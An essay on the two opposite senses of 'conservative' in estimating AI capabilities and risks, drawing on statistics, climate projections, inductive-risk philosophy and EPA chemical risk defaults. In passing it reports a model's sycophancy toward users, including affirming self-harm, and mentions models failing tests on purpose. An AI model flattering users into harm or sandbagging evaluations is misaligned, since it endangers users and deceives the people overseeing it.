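# Which direction counts as conservative when estimating AI capabilities and risks

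## Two opposite meanings of a conservative estimate

A conservative estimate is deliberately biased in a known direction, so that any error will probably be the less harmful kind. Accountants making conservative estimates value a company's assets low, while engineers doing the same put the load on a bridge high. This causes no confusion within either field, because everyone there knows which mistake the estimate guards against. People who write about the dangers of advanced AI draw on both traditions and call both low and high estimates conservative, sometimes for the same quantity.

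The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, uses "conservative" for estimates that come out too low. It notes that the worst behaviour testers find in a model is only a lower bound on the worst the model might do, and concludes that most AI risk evaluations are "conservatively biased toward underestimating worst case risks". Its example is OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o, which in April 2025 reportedly missed the model's tendency to flatter users so heavily that it affirmed some users' self-harm. Conservatism in this sense is a defect, and the agenda describes ways to reduce it.

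Other work in the same field uses "conservative" as praise and with the opposite meaning. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) calls an assumption conservative when it overestimates the risk or underestimates the strength of the safeguards. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) asks for "very conservative inference", meaning that researchers should scrutinise every claim of safety as though it were false. So a reader told only that an estimate of a model's danger is conservative cannot tell whether the true danger is probably greater or smaller.

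The two uses need separate names. *Evidential conservatism* means claiming no more capability or risk than the evidence shows. *Protective conservatism* means choosing an estimate that is consistent with the evidence but more likely to overstate danger than to understate it.

Someone who demands proof before accepting that a model is dangerous may be just as strict about evidence as someone who demands proof before accepting that it is safe. They can reach different conclusions because they put the burden of proof on opposite claims, and when evidence is thin, that choice more or less determines the answer.

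### One test result, two answers

These tests are of frontier models. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform many kinds of task. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines it by capability and sets no fixed minimum for size or computing power, so the models that count as frontier change as the technology advances. A capability evaluation tests what such a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer names in advance, committing to stronger safety or security measures once a model reaches it.

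Suppose testers ask a model to carry out one difficult step of a cyberattack without human help, and it fails all 20 attempts. What should the developer assume about the model's ability to carry out that step?

On the evidential view, the developer should not credit the model with this skill, because its observed success rate is zero.

The protective assessor asks instead how able a model could be and still fail 20 times. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, then the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries would produce this result 82% of the time. One that succeeds once in ten tries would still produce it 12% of the time. Only at a success rate of about 14% does the chance fall below one in twenty. A protective estimate would therefore sit somewhere near 14%, even though the testers never saw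 a success. (This also supposes that they got the best out of the model, which they may not have.)

The gap between zero and 14% matters in practice because an attacker need not stop at 20 attempts. Given 100 tries, even the model with a 1% success rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. More testing narrows the gap. After 20,000 straight failures, the same calculation gives a protective figure of about 0.015%. The two kinds of conservative estimate differ most where data is scarcest, which is often the case for new models and rare, severe harms.

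An assessor can also report an *uncertainty distribution* instead of a single number. The distribution shows how probability is spread over the possible values of an unknown quantity. The true value has a 95% chance of lying below the 95th *percentile* and an even chance of lying above or below the *median*, which is the 50th percentile. The *mean*, or expected value, is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities.

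The evidential and protective estimates can be far apart, as the example of the 20 failures shows. If the assessor began by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after the test the most probable rate is zero, the median is about 3%, the mean is about 4.5% and the 95th percentile is about 13%, close to the 14% calculated earlier by a slightly different method. The evidential estimate is at the bottom of this distribution and the protective one is near the top. An assessor who began by doubting that any current model could do the task would get a lower median, mean and 95th percentile.

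The mean exceeds the median here because the distribution is lopsided, since a success rate can be well above 3% but cannot fall below zero. Estimates of real harm can be far more lopsided. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) collected judgments about a scenario in which criminals use AI in ransomware attacks. The human experts' distribution for total risk had such a heavy upper tail that its mean was above the 75th percentile. The paper offers its risk models as a starting point and not as a forecast. Still, an analyst who reported the median of that distribution as a neutral middle figure would understate the average loss by a wide margin, because the average comes largely from outcomes that are unlikely and very bad.

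That example concerns risk, and the 20 attempts concern capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and a model's capability is only one factor in each. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to get from capability to risk in cases of misuse. Analysts first consider attackers with little or no AI, and estimate how often they try, how likely each necessary tactic is to work, and how much damage a successful attack does. They then ask experts how a given test result, such as a benchmark score, should change those estimates. Finally, they run the risk model many times, drawing values at random from the experts' ranges of uncertainty, to get a distribution for the total risk.

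A cautious estimate of capability therefore does not guarantee a cautious estimate of risk. An analyst might combine a low estimate of the model's capability with pessimistic estimates of the number of attackers and the damage, and the resulting risk estimate could be too high or too low. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists unsettled questions in capability assessment, and the first is how far capability tests can support decisions about risk at all.

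### Where the two habits come from

Evidential conservatism is the ordinary scientific caution about accepting new claims. A researcher can make a mistake by reporting an effect that does not exist (a type I error, or false positive) or by missing one that does (a type II error, or false negative). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), scientists generally treat the first as worse. Their usual tests of statistical significance guard against false positives but not false negatives, and whoever claims a new phenomenon has to prove it. This caution makes sense because other researchers will build on whatever is accepted.

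The habit can distort forecasts of danger, and the best-known argument that it has done so concerns the climate. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues proposed that climate scientists tend towards "erring on the side of least drama", meaning that they ask for more evidence for alarming conclusions than for mild ones. The group reviewed earlier comparisons between observed changes and the projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that assesses climate science, and interviewed scientists who worked on the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet.

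In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by an average of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the measured rise from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 millimetres a year. When the panel prepared its 2007 report, parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than the available computer models predicted. The panel's scientists assumed that the ice would flow at a roughly constant rate for the century, and they published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres of sea level rise by 2100, with caveats. They could instead have used the models with a warning, given several rough estimates side by side, or presented their total as a probable lower bound. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

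The panel had no solid evidence about how the ice would speed up, so it left any speedup out of its range. This is much like crediting the model with no skill after 20 failures. Several of those responsible told the interviewers that this was the best judgment possible at the time, and Brysse and colleagues accept that it may have been. Even so, a planner who took the top of the range as a worst case would have misread it.

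Brysse and colleagues think caution pushes scientists' estimates down, rather than just towards the middle, because scientists fear overestimating a threat more than underestimating it. If they feared both errors equally, their estimates should miss in both directions. The ozone interviews support this explanation. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that a severe ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said the agency would put out no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the interviewers that climate scientists' own best guesses were often more pessimistic than those in the IPCC's reports.

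They argue that political attack cannot be the whole explanation, because geologists in the 1980s were similarly reluctant to accept that a meteorite had killed off the dinosaurs, and no industry had a stake in that question.

The evidence for a general bias is only suggestive. The comparisons are few and overlap, and the IPCC's first report erred in the other direction, projecting more warming and sea-level rise than occurred. Its later statements about hurricanes roughly matched those of an independent group of experts. Sea level is the strongest case, and it is enough to show that careful people who follow the normal rules of their profession can produce an estimate that is too low for those who have to prepare for the harm.

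Protective conservatism developed among people who have to prepare for harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an aircraft engine that might have a serious defect. Nearly everyone would ground the aircraft without waiting for proof, since a needless delay does far less harm than a failure in the air. Structural engineers reason the same way when they design a bridge to carry two or three times the heaviest load they predict.

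In public health, past mistakes showed the danger of waiting for proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, whose danger to the lungs officials disregarded because it had not been scientifically proven. The proof came too late to prevent severe damage. At a 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it.

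Critics have objected that anyone who systematically gives alarming evidence extra weight will end up with false beliefs and may do more harm than good in the long run. The usual reply is that the purpose of ordinary science is to find the truth, while regulatory science, which supports decisions about public safety, is mainly meant to reduce harm and can reasonably rely on weaker evidence. If studies of a new chemical are worrying but inconclusive, a toxicologist should not write in a textbook that it is poisonous, but a regulator can still restrict it based on those studies.

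That reply seems right, but it holds only while people keep the two kinds of estimate separate, which AI developers often do not. They publish a test result as a measurement of what a model can do, also use it to justify releasing the model, and call the same number "conservative" for both purposes.

American regulators of chemicals met this difficulty decades earlier, and their standard vocabulary dates from the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book, which distinguishes risk assessment from risk management. Kreeger's *Assessing the Terms of Risk* gives both definitions. Assessment characterises the harm that exposure to an environmental hazard might do to people, while management weighs the possible policies and selects one, using the assessment along with social and economic considerations. Caution can enter at either stage.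 An assessor can report a deliberately high number, or report the whole distribution and let the manager decide how large a safety margin to apply. An assessor who reports only "no capability" or only "14%" after the 20 failed attempts has already made part of the manager's decision, perhaps without the manager knowing.

Two bodies that figure in American disputes about radiation share the initials NRC. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the federal agency that licenses nuclear power plants. The National Research Council, which the National Academy of Sciences founded, advises the federal government on scientific questions. Many writers, including Brysse and colleagues, call the Council the NRC, but from here on NRC means only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

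## How the decision and the cost of errors set the cautious direction

Evidential and protective conservatism can look like two temperaments, one sceptical and one anxious. A single argument accounts for both:

1. An estimate of a capability or a risk does good or harm only through what people do because of it.
2. The true value may be higher or lower than the estimate, and the two errors lead people into different mistakes.
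3. For most decisions, one of these mistakes costs more than the other.
4. A cautious estimate leans away from the costlier mistake.
5. So no number is cautious in itself, only for a particular decision.

*The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* (Finkel, 1994) supports the first premise by arguing that people who manage risks, unlike scientists, cannot decline to give an estimate until better evidence arrives. If they reserve judgment about a chemical, they are in effect deciding to keep the existing rules. Similarly, an AI developer with a finished model and an inconclusive test must either release the model or hold it back.

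The third premise has exceptions. Someone who has bet on the exact value, for example, loses as much by guessing too high as by guessing too low. But Finkel thinks the premise clearly holds in public health. If regulators overestimate a risk, society spends more money than it would have chosen to, and if they underestimate it, more people die than society would have accepted. Whatever monetary value society placed on a life, it would still have to decide whether to err high or low when it did not know how many lives were at stake.

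The fourth premise is close to a definition, but it covers both a scientist who fears false discoveries and a regulator who fears letting people be poisoned.

Whether a high or low estimate of a model's skill is cautious depends on the decision, even when the test result is the same. Suppose a model failed all 20 attempts at one step of a cyberattack. For its developer, who must decide how heavily to guard it, the cautious estimate is high, because assuming too little skill would be the worse mistake. For a hospital that wants the model to search its own network for weaknesses, the cautious estimate is low, because assuming too much skill would lead the hospital to trust a search that misses most of them.

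### How far to lean

How far to lean in the cautious direction depends on how unequal the costs of underestimation and overestimation are. In the simplest case, the cost of an error is proportional to its size, with each unit of underestimation costing c_under and each unit of overestimation costing c_over.

Imagine raising the estimate by a tiny amount. If the true value lies above the estimate, the change saves c_under per unit. If the true value lies below, the change costs c_over per unit. Let *F* be the probability that the true value lies below the estimate. Raising the estimate is worthwhile as long as (1 − *F*) × c_under is greater than *F* × c_over, and the best place to stop is where the two are equal:

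*F* = c_under / (c_under + c_over)

The best single estimate is therefore a percentile of the uncertainty distribution, and the costs determine which one. If both errors cost the same, it is the median. If underestimating costs nine times as much as overestimating, it is the 90th percentile, and if overestimating costs nine times as much, it is the 10th. An agency that always uses the 95th percentile is treating underestimation as 19 times as costly as overestimation, whether or not it chose that ratio deliberately.

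If every success rate was equally likely before the 20 failures, a developer for whom underestimating the rate is nine times as bad as overestimating it should plan for a rate of about 10%. A hospital for which overestimating is nine times as bad as underestimating should count on about 0.5%.

The cost of an error need not be proportional to its size. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) notes that the mean is the best forecast when costs grow with the square of the error, and the most probable value is best when every miss costs the same. *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018) covers squared costs that are higher for errors in one direction. The best forecast is then an *expectile*, roughly a mean that gives extra weight to errors in the costlier direction. The costs of catastrophic harms may well grow faster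 than the error, in which case the quantile rule could shift the estimate too little in the cautious direction.

Finkel uses the same facts to argue that choosing a central estimate is also a value judgment, not a purely scientific choice. An assessor who reports the most probable value acts as though neither the size nor the direction of an error mattered, which is an odd judgment for a safety agency to make.

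Many decisions about AI models are yes-or-no, and the same rule applies to them. Suppose a developer has promised extra security for any model that succeeds at the attack step more than 5% of the time, and that wrongly withholding the security would be nine times as bad as wrongly adding it. The developer should then add it whenever there is more than a 10% chance that the model's success rate is above 5%, that is, whenever the 90th percentile of the estimate is above 5%. After 20 failures that chance is still about 34%, so the developer should add the security even though the most probable success rate, the median and the mean are all under 5%.

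With more evidence, a developer can be just as cautious while using an estimate closer to the central one. Finkel distinguishes the *level* of conservatism, the percentile at which an estimate sits, from the *amount*, its distance from the central estimate. In his example, physicists know the speed of light so well that their 99th percentile might be only one mile per second above their best estimate. For the developer, the 90th percentile is about 7 percentage points above the median after 20 failures, but less than a hundredth of a point above it after 20,000.

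### Leaving for the airport

In 1993 an industry coalition mocked the EPA's risk estimates by comparing them to inflated predictions of how long a taxi takes to reach Washington's Dulles Airport. Finkel replied that a traveller wants an inflated prediction, because she would rather be ten minutes early for a plane than ten minutes late. If an adviser did not know whether she would find a dozen ticket agents and no queue, or one agent and a 20-minute queue, she would allow for the queue rather than ask for a best estimate somewhere in between.

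Other members of the committee replied in the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment* that most travellers would rather hear the possible travel times and how likely each one is. For example, the drive might normally take 30 minutes, with a 20% chance that traffic adds 10 to 30 minutes and less than a 5% chance that the trip takes over an hour.

The traveller has to leave at one particular time, so Finkel is right that she needs a single number and that it should be generous. But the range lets her choose that number herself. If the possible delays are spread evenly, a traveller who minds being late nine times as much as waiting should allow 50 minutes, and one who minds both equally should allow 30. (In practice, being late suddenly becomes much worse when the gate closes, so an anxious traveller might allow longer still.) An adviser who supplies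 only "50 minutes" has guessed how much she minds missing the plane. Finkel later wrote that he too wanted assessors to report distributions, and that his critics had misread him.

### Inputs that pull in opposite directions

A risk estimate usually combines several inputs, and setting all of them high does not always produce a high estimate. For an AI model, the relevant figure is often the *added risk*, which is the risk of some harm with the model minus the risk without it. In an invented example, analysts put the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack at 3–6% with the model available and 1–2% without it.

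| Choice of inputs | Risk with AI | Risk without AI | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First high, second low | 6% | 1% | 5 points |
| Both high | 6% | 2% | 4 points |
| Both low | 3% | 1% | 2 points |
| First low, second high | 3% | 2% | 1 point |

The most protective answer is 5 points, which requires a *low* estimate of the risk without AI. An analyst who sets both inputs high because that seems safe gets 4 points.

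Whether 5 points is a real possibility depends on why the inputs are uncertain. The main unknown may be how many people want to carry out such an attack, with the AI model roughly tripling the risk whatever that number is. If so, a 1% risk without AI becomes 3% with it, and 2% becomes 6%, so the added risk is between 2 and 4 points. An analyst could get 5 only by subtracting a risk that assumes few attackers from one that assumes many. Analysts who simulate the risk thousands of times can avoid this by using the same number of attackers with and without AI in each run.

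Cautious estimates of how well safeguards work also have to be low. If a developer's filters stop somewhere between 80% and 95% of harmful requests, the protective assumption is 80%, which lets through four times as many harmful requests as 95% does. Clymer and colleagues' definition of a conservative assumption already allows for this. Engineers who model reactor accidents see similar reversals in which direction is conservative.

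Benefits to defenders are harder to estimate cautiously, because the skill that helps an attacker find a flaw in a program also helps its owner find and repair it. An analyst who subtracts these benefits from the harm can be cautious by estimating them low. However, if the analyst assumes a very capable model when counting attacks and a weak one when counting repairs, the result may describe a model that could not exist. It is safer to calculate the net harm for a weak model, a moderately capable one and a very capable one, and see which is worst.

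### When overestimating is dangerous too

In the examples so far, overestimating a danger has mostly wasted money or time. MacGillivray, in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* (2019), complains that philosophers nearly always describe it that way, and lists precautions that lead to deaths. Strict testing protects patients from bad drugs but also delays good drugs that other patients need. A levee can encourage people to settle on a flood plain, where they are in great danger if water rises over it. MacGillivray also points out that regulators routinely overestimate the cost of compliance, and concludes that nobody can say which error is worse without knowing what action is being considered, rather than that overregulation is the bigger problem.

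If a model is good at finding flaws in software, a high estimate of its ability might lead the developer to delay it, leaving defenders without a tool for fixing their systems. Suppose each unit of underestimation does 9 units of harm and each unit of overestimation does 1, so the developer uses the 90th percentile as its estimate. If the delay leaves enough flaws open to add 5 to the harm from overestimating, the right percentile falls to 9/15, or the 60th. If it adds 11, the right percentile is 9/21, or about the 43rd, so the same rule now puts the cautious estimate below the median. The developer might do better to change the action. If it gave the model to trusted defenders first, overestimating would do less harm and a high estimate would be cautious again.

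A high estimate can also alarm competitors. Finkel defends conservatism by comparing it with military intelligence. He observes that hardly anyone tells the Department of Defense to plan around its best estimate of the chance of attack; people expect it to plan for how high that chance might reasonably be. The comparison supports his case less well than he suggests, because a country that arms itself against the worst its rival might do gives the rival a reason to arm as well. Similarly, a developer that announces an alarmingly capable model may convince other companies that they are behind, and they may cut their safety testing to catch up.

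In that case the harm comes from announcing a high estimate, not from the developer's own precautions, so the developer can guard the model as though the high estimate were true and publish the whole range. This works less well if the precautions reveal the estimate. How strongly rivals would react is hard to judge, and a low estimate could also speed up a race by making it seem safe to hurry.

False alarms do harm more slowly than missed dangers. If missing a real danger is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, it makes sense to act on a danger that has only a 10% chance of being real. Warnings issued at that threshold will be false nine times in ten, even if the probabilities are correct. People who heard only "this model is dangerous" will remember nine mistakes and may ignore the tenth warning. NASA's 1992 ozone warning met with some of this distrust. Stating the probability along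 with the warning should help. It also makes sense to require stronger evidence for a public alarm than for a quiet precaution, because the alarm uses up more trust.

### Should scientists weigh the costs at all?

Someone has to set the cost ratio, and philosophers have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether it should be the scientist. They call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

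Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists cannot avoid such judgments. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so to accept or reject one, scientists must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug did not contain a lethal amount of poison, but could accept less certainty that a batch of belt buckles was sound. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's physicists had required before they concluded that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that probability was high enough.

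Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis involves value judgments, and concluded that scientists should state probabilities and let others decide what to do, without accepting any hypotheses themselves. Suppose tests on a sample make it likely that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. The probability might be high enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but not children. Whether a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict will mislead either the doctor or the vet. Applying the strictest standard to every use does not help, because it is too strict for the less demanding ones. This counts against publishing a single protective figure for an AI model's ability and expecting everyone to use it.

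Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists only assign probabilities to hypotheses and don't accept them. He argued that a scientist who says the probability is 90% has accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 90%. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that his view had serious difficulties. For example, physics textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without attaching probabilities to them.

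Jeffrey also considered what to do when nobody can justify any probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald had proposed the *minimax* rule, which is to choose the policy whose largest expected loss is smallest. Jeffrey called this extreme conservatism, because it treats nature as an opponent who picks whatever will hurt us most. He allowed that such caution is sometimes right, but said we have no account of when. His objection is somewhat weaker for AI misuse, because attackers do look for what will hurt most. It still applies fully to the model's ability, since nobody chose that ability to defeat the assessor (leaving aside a model that fails tests on purpose).

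Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), shifted the argument to decisions that scientists make before they have any probability to report. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and regulators came to rely on it. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven who did it in 1990, at the request of the paper industry, settled their disagreements by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their count. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will tend to make dioxin look safer than it is, and one who calls them all cancerous will do the opposite. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not fully solve this, because liver damage at the higher doses is visible on the slide.

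Designing a study involves similar choices. The Dow study had 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a dose that gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred. Larger studies miss fewer effects, but Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year study of only 200 rats. Whoever designs the study has to decide how many missed effects are tolerable, because regulators who see only the finished results cannot make that decision.

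MacGillivray argues that risk assessors should try to describe the world accurately and leave the values to an explicit decision analysis. When a choice is doubtful, they can do the calculation both ways and report how much the result changes. If they shade their estimates instead, they must first guess how the estimates will be used. Overestimating a flood risk, for example, has different consequences depending on whether the government responds by moving people away or by improving the evacuation plan. Estimates also get used in decisions that the assessor never imagined, and shading them lets unelected assessors make value judgments.

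Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, reply that somebody still has to choose which models to run and when to stop adding more, and that no formal method settles all of these choices. They accept that scientists should not impose their private values on the public, but think scientists could take their values from public consultation or the law that set up the agency. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, likewise concludes that, for practical reasons, scientists who advise governments have to make value judgments.

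Jeffrey and MacGillivray seem to be right about the final step. The quantile rule takes the distribution and the cost ratio as separate inputs, so an assessor can supply the distribution and leave the cost ratio to whoever makes the decision. Douglas is right about the earlier steps, and AI testing has borderline cases like her slides. Suppose that in two of the 20 "failed" attempts the model completed the attack step, but only after the time limit. The 90th percentile for the success rate is about 10% if the grader counts these as failures and about 23% if the grader counts them as successes. A decision-maker who hears only "no successes in 20" cannot recover the second figure, whatever cost ratio they apply. Reporting both counts would take the testers almost no extra work, but they would still have to judge which runs were borderline, and for that they need to know what decision the test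 will inform.

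## Default assumptions and safety factors in chemical risk assessment

When evidence about a chemical's risks is incomplete, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) mostly relies on rules set beforehand instead of arguing each case afresh. These rules are called *default assumptions*, and assessors use them until specific evidence replaces them. For example, the EPA assumes that a chemical that causes cancer in animals can also cause it in people.

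In 1994 the National Research Council committee on which Finkel and his critics sat reviewed these rules in *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment*. The committee thought the EPA was right to have them, because without fixed rules officials could pick a model for each chemical according to whether regulating it was politically convenient. Defaults also assign the burden of proof, so a manufacturer that thinks the EPA is too strict about its product has to supply the evidence.

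The committee found that most of the defaults were protective, but that the EPA had never explained the policy behind them.

The EPA has traditionally used different procedures for cancer and other harms. It usually assumes that any dose of a carcinogen carries some risk of cancer, but for most other harms it assumes that a small enough dose is harmless.

### Reference doses

A *reference dose* is an estimate of how much of a chemical people, including sensitive people, could take in every day of their lives without appreciable risk of harm. The formula is:

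reference dose = *D* / (*F*₁ × *F*₂ × *F*₃ × …)

*D* is the highest dose at which researchers saw no harm, usually in animals. Each *F* is a safety factor, which the EPA calls an uncertainty factor. One factor allows for the possibility that people are more sensitive than the test animals, and another for differences between people. Assessors add more if the study was short, if every dose tested did some harm, or if nobody has done a certain kind of study, such as one on reproduction. Each factor is normally 10, 3 or 1. (The 3 is a rounded square root of 10, so assessors count two 3s as 10.)

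Suppose researchers feed a solvent to rats for 90 days. Rats that get 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day develop liver damage, and rats that get 10 do not. The assessor starts from 10 and divides by three factors of 10, one for the step from rats to people, one for human variation and one because 90 days is much less than a lifetime. The reference dose is 0.01 milligrams per kilogram a day, or 0.7 milligrams a day for a 70-kilogram adult. If a two-year study later finds that 10 milligrams is still harmless, the third factor drops to 1 and the reference dose rises tenfold, which gives a manufacturer a reason to pay for the longer study.

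The method goes back to 1954, when Lehman and Fitzhugh, toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed a 100-fold margin of safety for chemicals in food. They proposed it because people might be more sensitive than animals, some people are more sensitive than others, and the many chemicals in a diet might act together. They offered 100 as a reasonable target and did not derive it from data. Later regulators explained it as a factor of 10 for differences between animals and people, multiplied by a factor of 10 for differences among people, with no allowance for chemicals acting together.

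### Whether the tenfold factors are cautious

Part of each tenfold "safety factor" corrects for expected differences in sensitivity, so the factor provides less extra margin than its name suggests. Suppose a chemical harms the average person at 10 milligrams a day and the most sensitive 1% of people at 1 milligram. Dividing the average person's dose by 10 gives 1 milligram, which leaves the sensitive group no margin.

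How often a factor of 10 is enough depends on how much people vary in sensitivity, and the evidence is mixed. Dourson and Stara (1983) looked at how steeply deaths rose with dose in rat studies of 490 chemicals, and found that a factor of 10 covered the variation for about nine in ten of them. But laboratory rats are much more alike than people are. Hattis, Banati and Goble (1999) used human data to estimate what happens when a dose that harms 5% of people is cut to a tenth. The smaller dose would still harm slightly fewer than one person in 10,000 for a typical chemical, and a few in every thousand for a chemical whose effects vary unusually widely between people.

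The factor for animals can also be too small. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960, harms human embryos at less than a tenth of the dose needed in rats. That is an extreme case. For other chemicals, people are less sensitive than the test animals, so the factor does provide a margin of safety.

Another weakness of the starting dose *D* is that small studies tend to produce a higher *D*, and so a more lenient reference dose. If none of 50 animals shows harm, the true rate of harm at that dose could still be about 6%, by the same calculation as for the model that failed 20 times. If none of 10 animals does, it could be about 26%. The first step of this protective formula is therefore evidential, since it assumes that no harm occurred if none was observed.

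For this reason the EPA now prefers a *benchmark dose* where the data allow it. Assessors fit a curve to the results, estimate the dose that causes a small, fixed amount of harm, such as an effect in 10% of subjects, and start from the lower 95% confidence limit on that dose. In one study of people breathing formaldehyde, the best estimate of the concentration that irritated the eyes was 0.69 parts per million (ppm) and the lower limit was 0.50 ppm. With fewer volunteers the lower limit would probably have been lower, so a weak study now leads to a stricter exposure limit.

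The tenfold factors seem to protect most people from most chemicals. But they protect much less than their size suggests, and they may not protect some sensitive people at all.

### From animal tumours to human cancer risk

Cancer studies in animals can reliably detect an effect only when it causes tumours in more than about 1% of the animals. Regulators often care about risks as low as one in a million, so they have to extrapolate down by a factor of about 10,000. The EPA's 1986 cancer guidelines set out the steps for doing this. That year the economists Nichols and Zeckhauser argued in *The Perils of Prudence* that almost every step pushed the risk estimate up.

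Assessors began with the species, strain and sex that had proved most sensitive. The EPA justified this mainly on the grounds that some people are more sensitive than others. Nichols and Zeckhauser objected that other people are average or less sensitive, and that an estimate for the whole population should count them too.

Next, assessors counted benign tumours along with malignant ones, because some benign tumours become malignant and a chemical that causes benign tumours in rats might cause malignant ones in people. Most benign tumours never become malignant, so counting them usually overstates the risk.

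The third step converted the animals' dose into a human one. A person weighs about 2,300 times as much as a 30-gram mouse, so the simplest conversion multiplies the mouse's dose by 2,300. The EPA scaled by body surface instead. Surface area grows roughly as the two-thirds power of weight, so a person has about 180 times a mouse's surface, and the EPA assumed that 180 times the mouse's dose would be as dangerous to a person. The estimated risk is about 13 times as high with this method as with scaling by weight, or about 6 times as high if the test animals are rats, which are bigger. Nichols and Zeckhauser noted that studies of chemicals tested in several species gave little reason to prefer either method.

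The fourth and fifth steps extended the results to low doses. In the model that the EPA used, the probability of cancer at dose *d* is

*P*(*d*) = 1 − exp(−(*q*₀ + *q*₁*d* + *q*₂*d*² + …))

where the *q*s are numbers, zero or higher, that assessors fit to the animal data. When *d* is very small, *d*² and higher powers hardly matter, and the added risk is about *q*₁ × *d*, which is a straight line. If the best-fitting *q*₁ is zero, the low-dose risk almost vanishes. But the EPA used the largest *q*₁ that the data could not rule out at the 95% confidence level, and this is practically never zero. So the method produced a straight line at low doses even when the data curved. According to Nichols and Zeckhauser, using the 95% limit usually doubled or tripled the estimate, and occasionally raised it by several powers of ten. The straight line itself often gave risks hundreds or thousands of times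 as high as other models fitted to the same data.

A straight line can fit dose-response data badly, as it does for formaldehyde. Rats that breathed it at 14.3 ppm developed many nasal cancers. A line drawn from that result down to zero predicts 37 tumours at 5.6 ppm and 15 at 2 ppm, but researchers found only two at 5.6 ppm and none at 2 ppm. These results do not show what happens at much lower concentrations, where any effect would be too rare to see in a few hundred rats.

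The EPA used the linear model as its default without claiming to know that the model was correct. The National Academies committee gave two scientific grounds for this choice: the model had substantial support in data and biological theory, and it was more protective than most plausible alternatives. The third ground was a value judgment, the agency's policy of preferring a protective model when it did not know which model was right.

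The EPA issued new guidelines in 2005, which keep most of this structure but soften some of it.

| Default in 1986 | What the 2005 guidelines advise |
|---|---|
| Use the most sensitive animals | Still an option, but assessors may also combine studies or present several results |
| Count benign tumours | Count them if they can progress to the related malignant tumours |
| Scale by body surface | Scale swallowed doses by the three-quarters power of weight, which raises the risk about 7-fold for mice and 4-fold for rats |
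| Assume a straight line at low doses | Keep the line for chemicals that damage DNA directly and for those whose mechanism is unknown |
| Use the 95% upper limit on the slope | Take the 95% lower limit on a dose that causes a set rate of tumours, often 10%, and draw a line from there to zero |

The agency became more protective in one respect. In companion guidance from 2005, it tells assessors to multiply the estimated risk from DNA-damaging chemicals by 10 for exposure before age two and by 3 for exposure from age two until 16, unless they have data on the specific chemical's effects at those ages.

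The straight line often matters more than the other choices. Suppose the lower limit on the dose that gives cancer to 10% of people is 20 milligrams per kilogram a day. The slope of the line is then 0.1/20, or 0.005, and the dose that carries a one-in-a-million risk is 0.0002 milligrams per kilogram a day. If assessors decided instead that the chemical was harmless below some dose, they might divide 20 by 100 and get 0.2, a thousand times as much. If the line were correct, that dose would give cancer to one person in a thousand.

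### Changes at the EPA in 2025 and 2026

The EPA's 2005 guidelines let assessors drop the default assumption that cancer risk is proportional to dose at low doses when they have enough evidence about how a chemical causes cancer. The agency can therefore change its practice one chemical at a time without rewriting the guidelines, and it has started with formaldehyde.

At the end of 2024 the EPA completed a formaldehyde evaluation that included a cancer estimate. *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (December 2025) would drop that estimate. The agency now argues that formaldehyde causes nasal cancer by repeatedly killing cells, which the body then replaces, and that this requires higher concentrations than irritation of the eyes and nose does. A limit that prevents irritation would therefore prevent cancer too. One of the agency's scientific advisory committees had mostly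 favoured assuming a threshold dose for cancer risk over assuming that risk rises in a straight line with dose.

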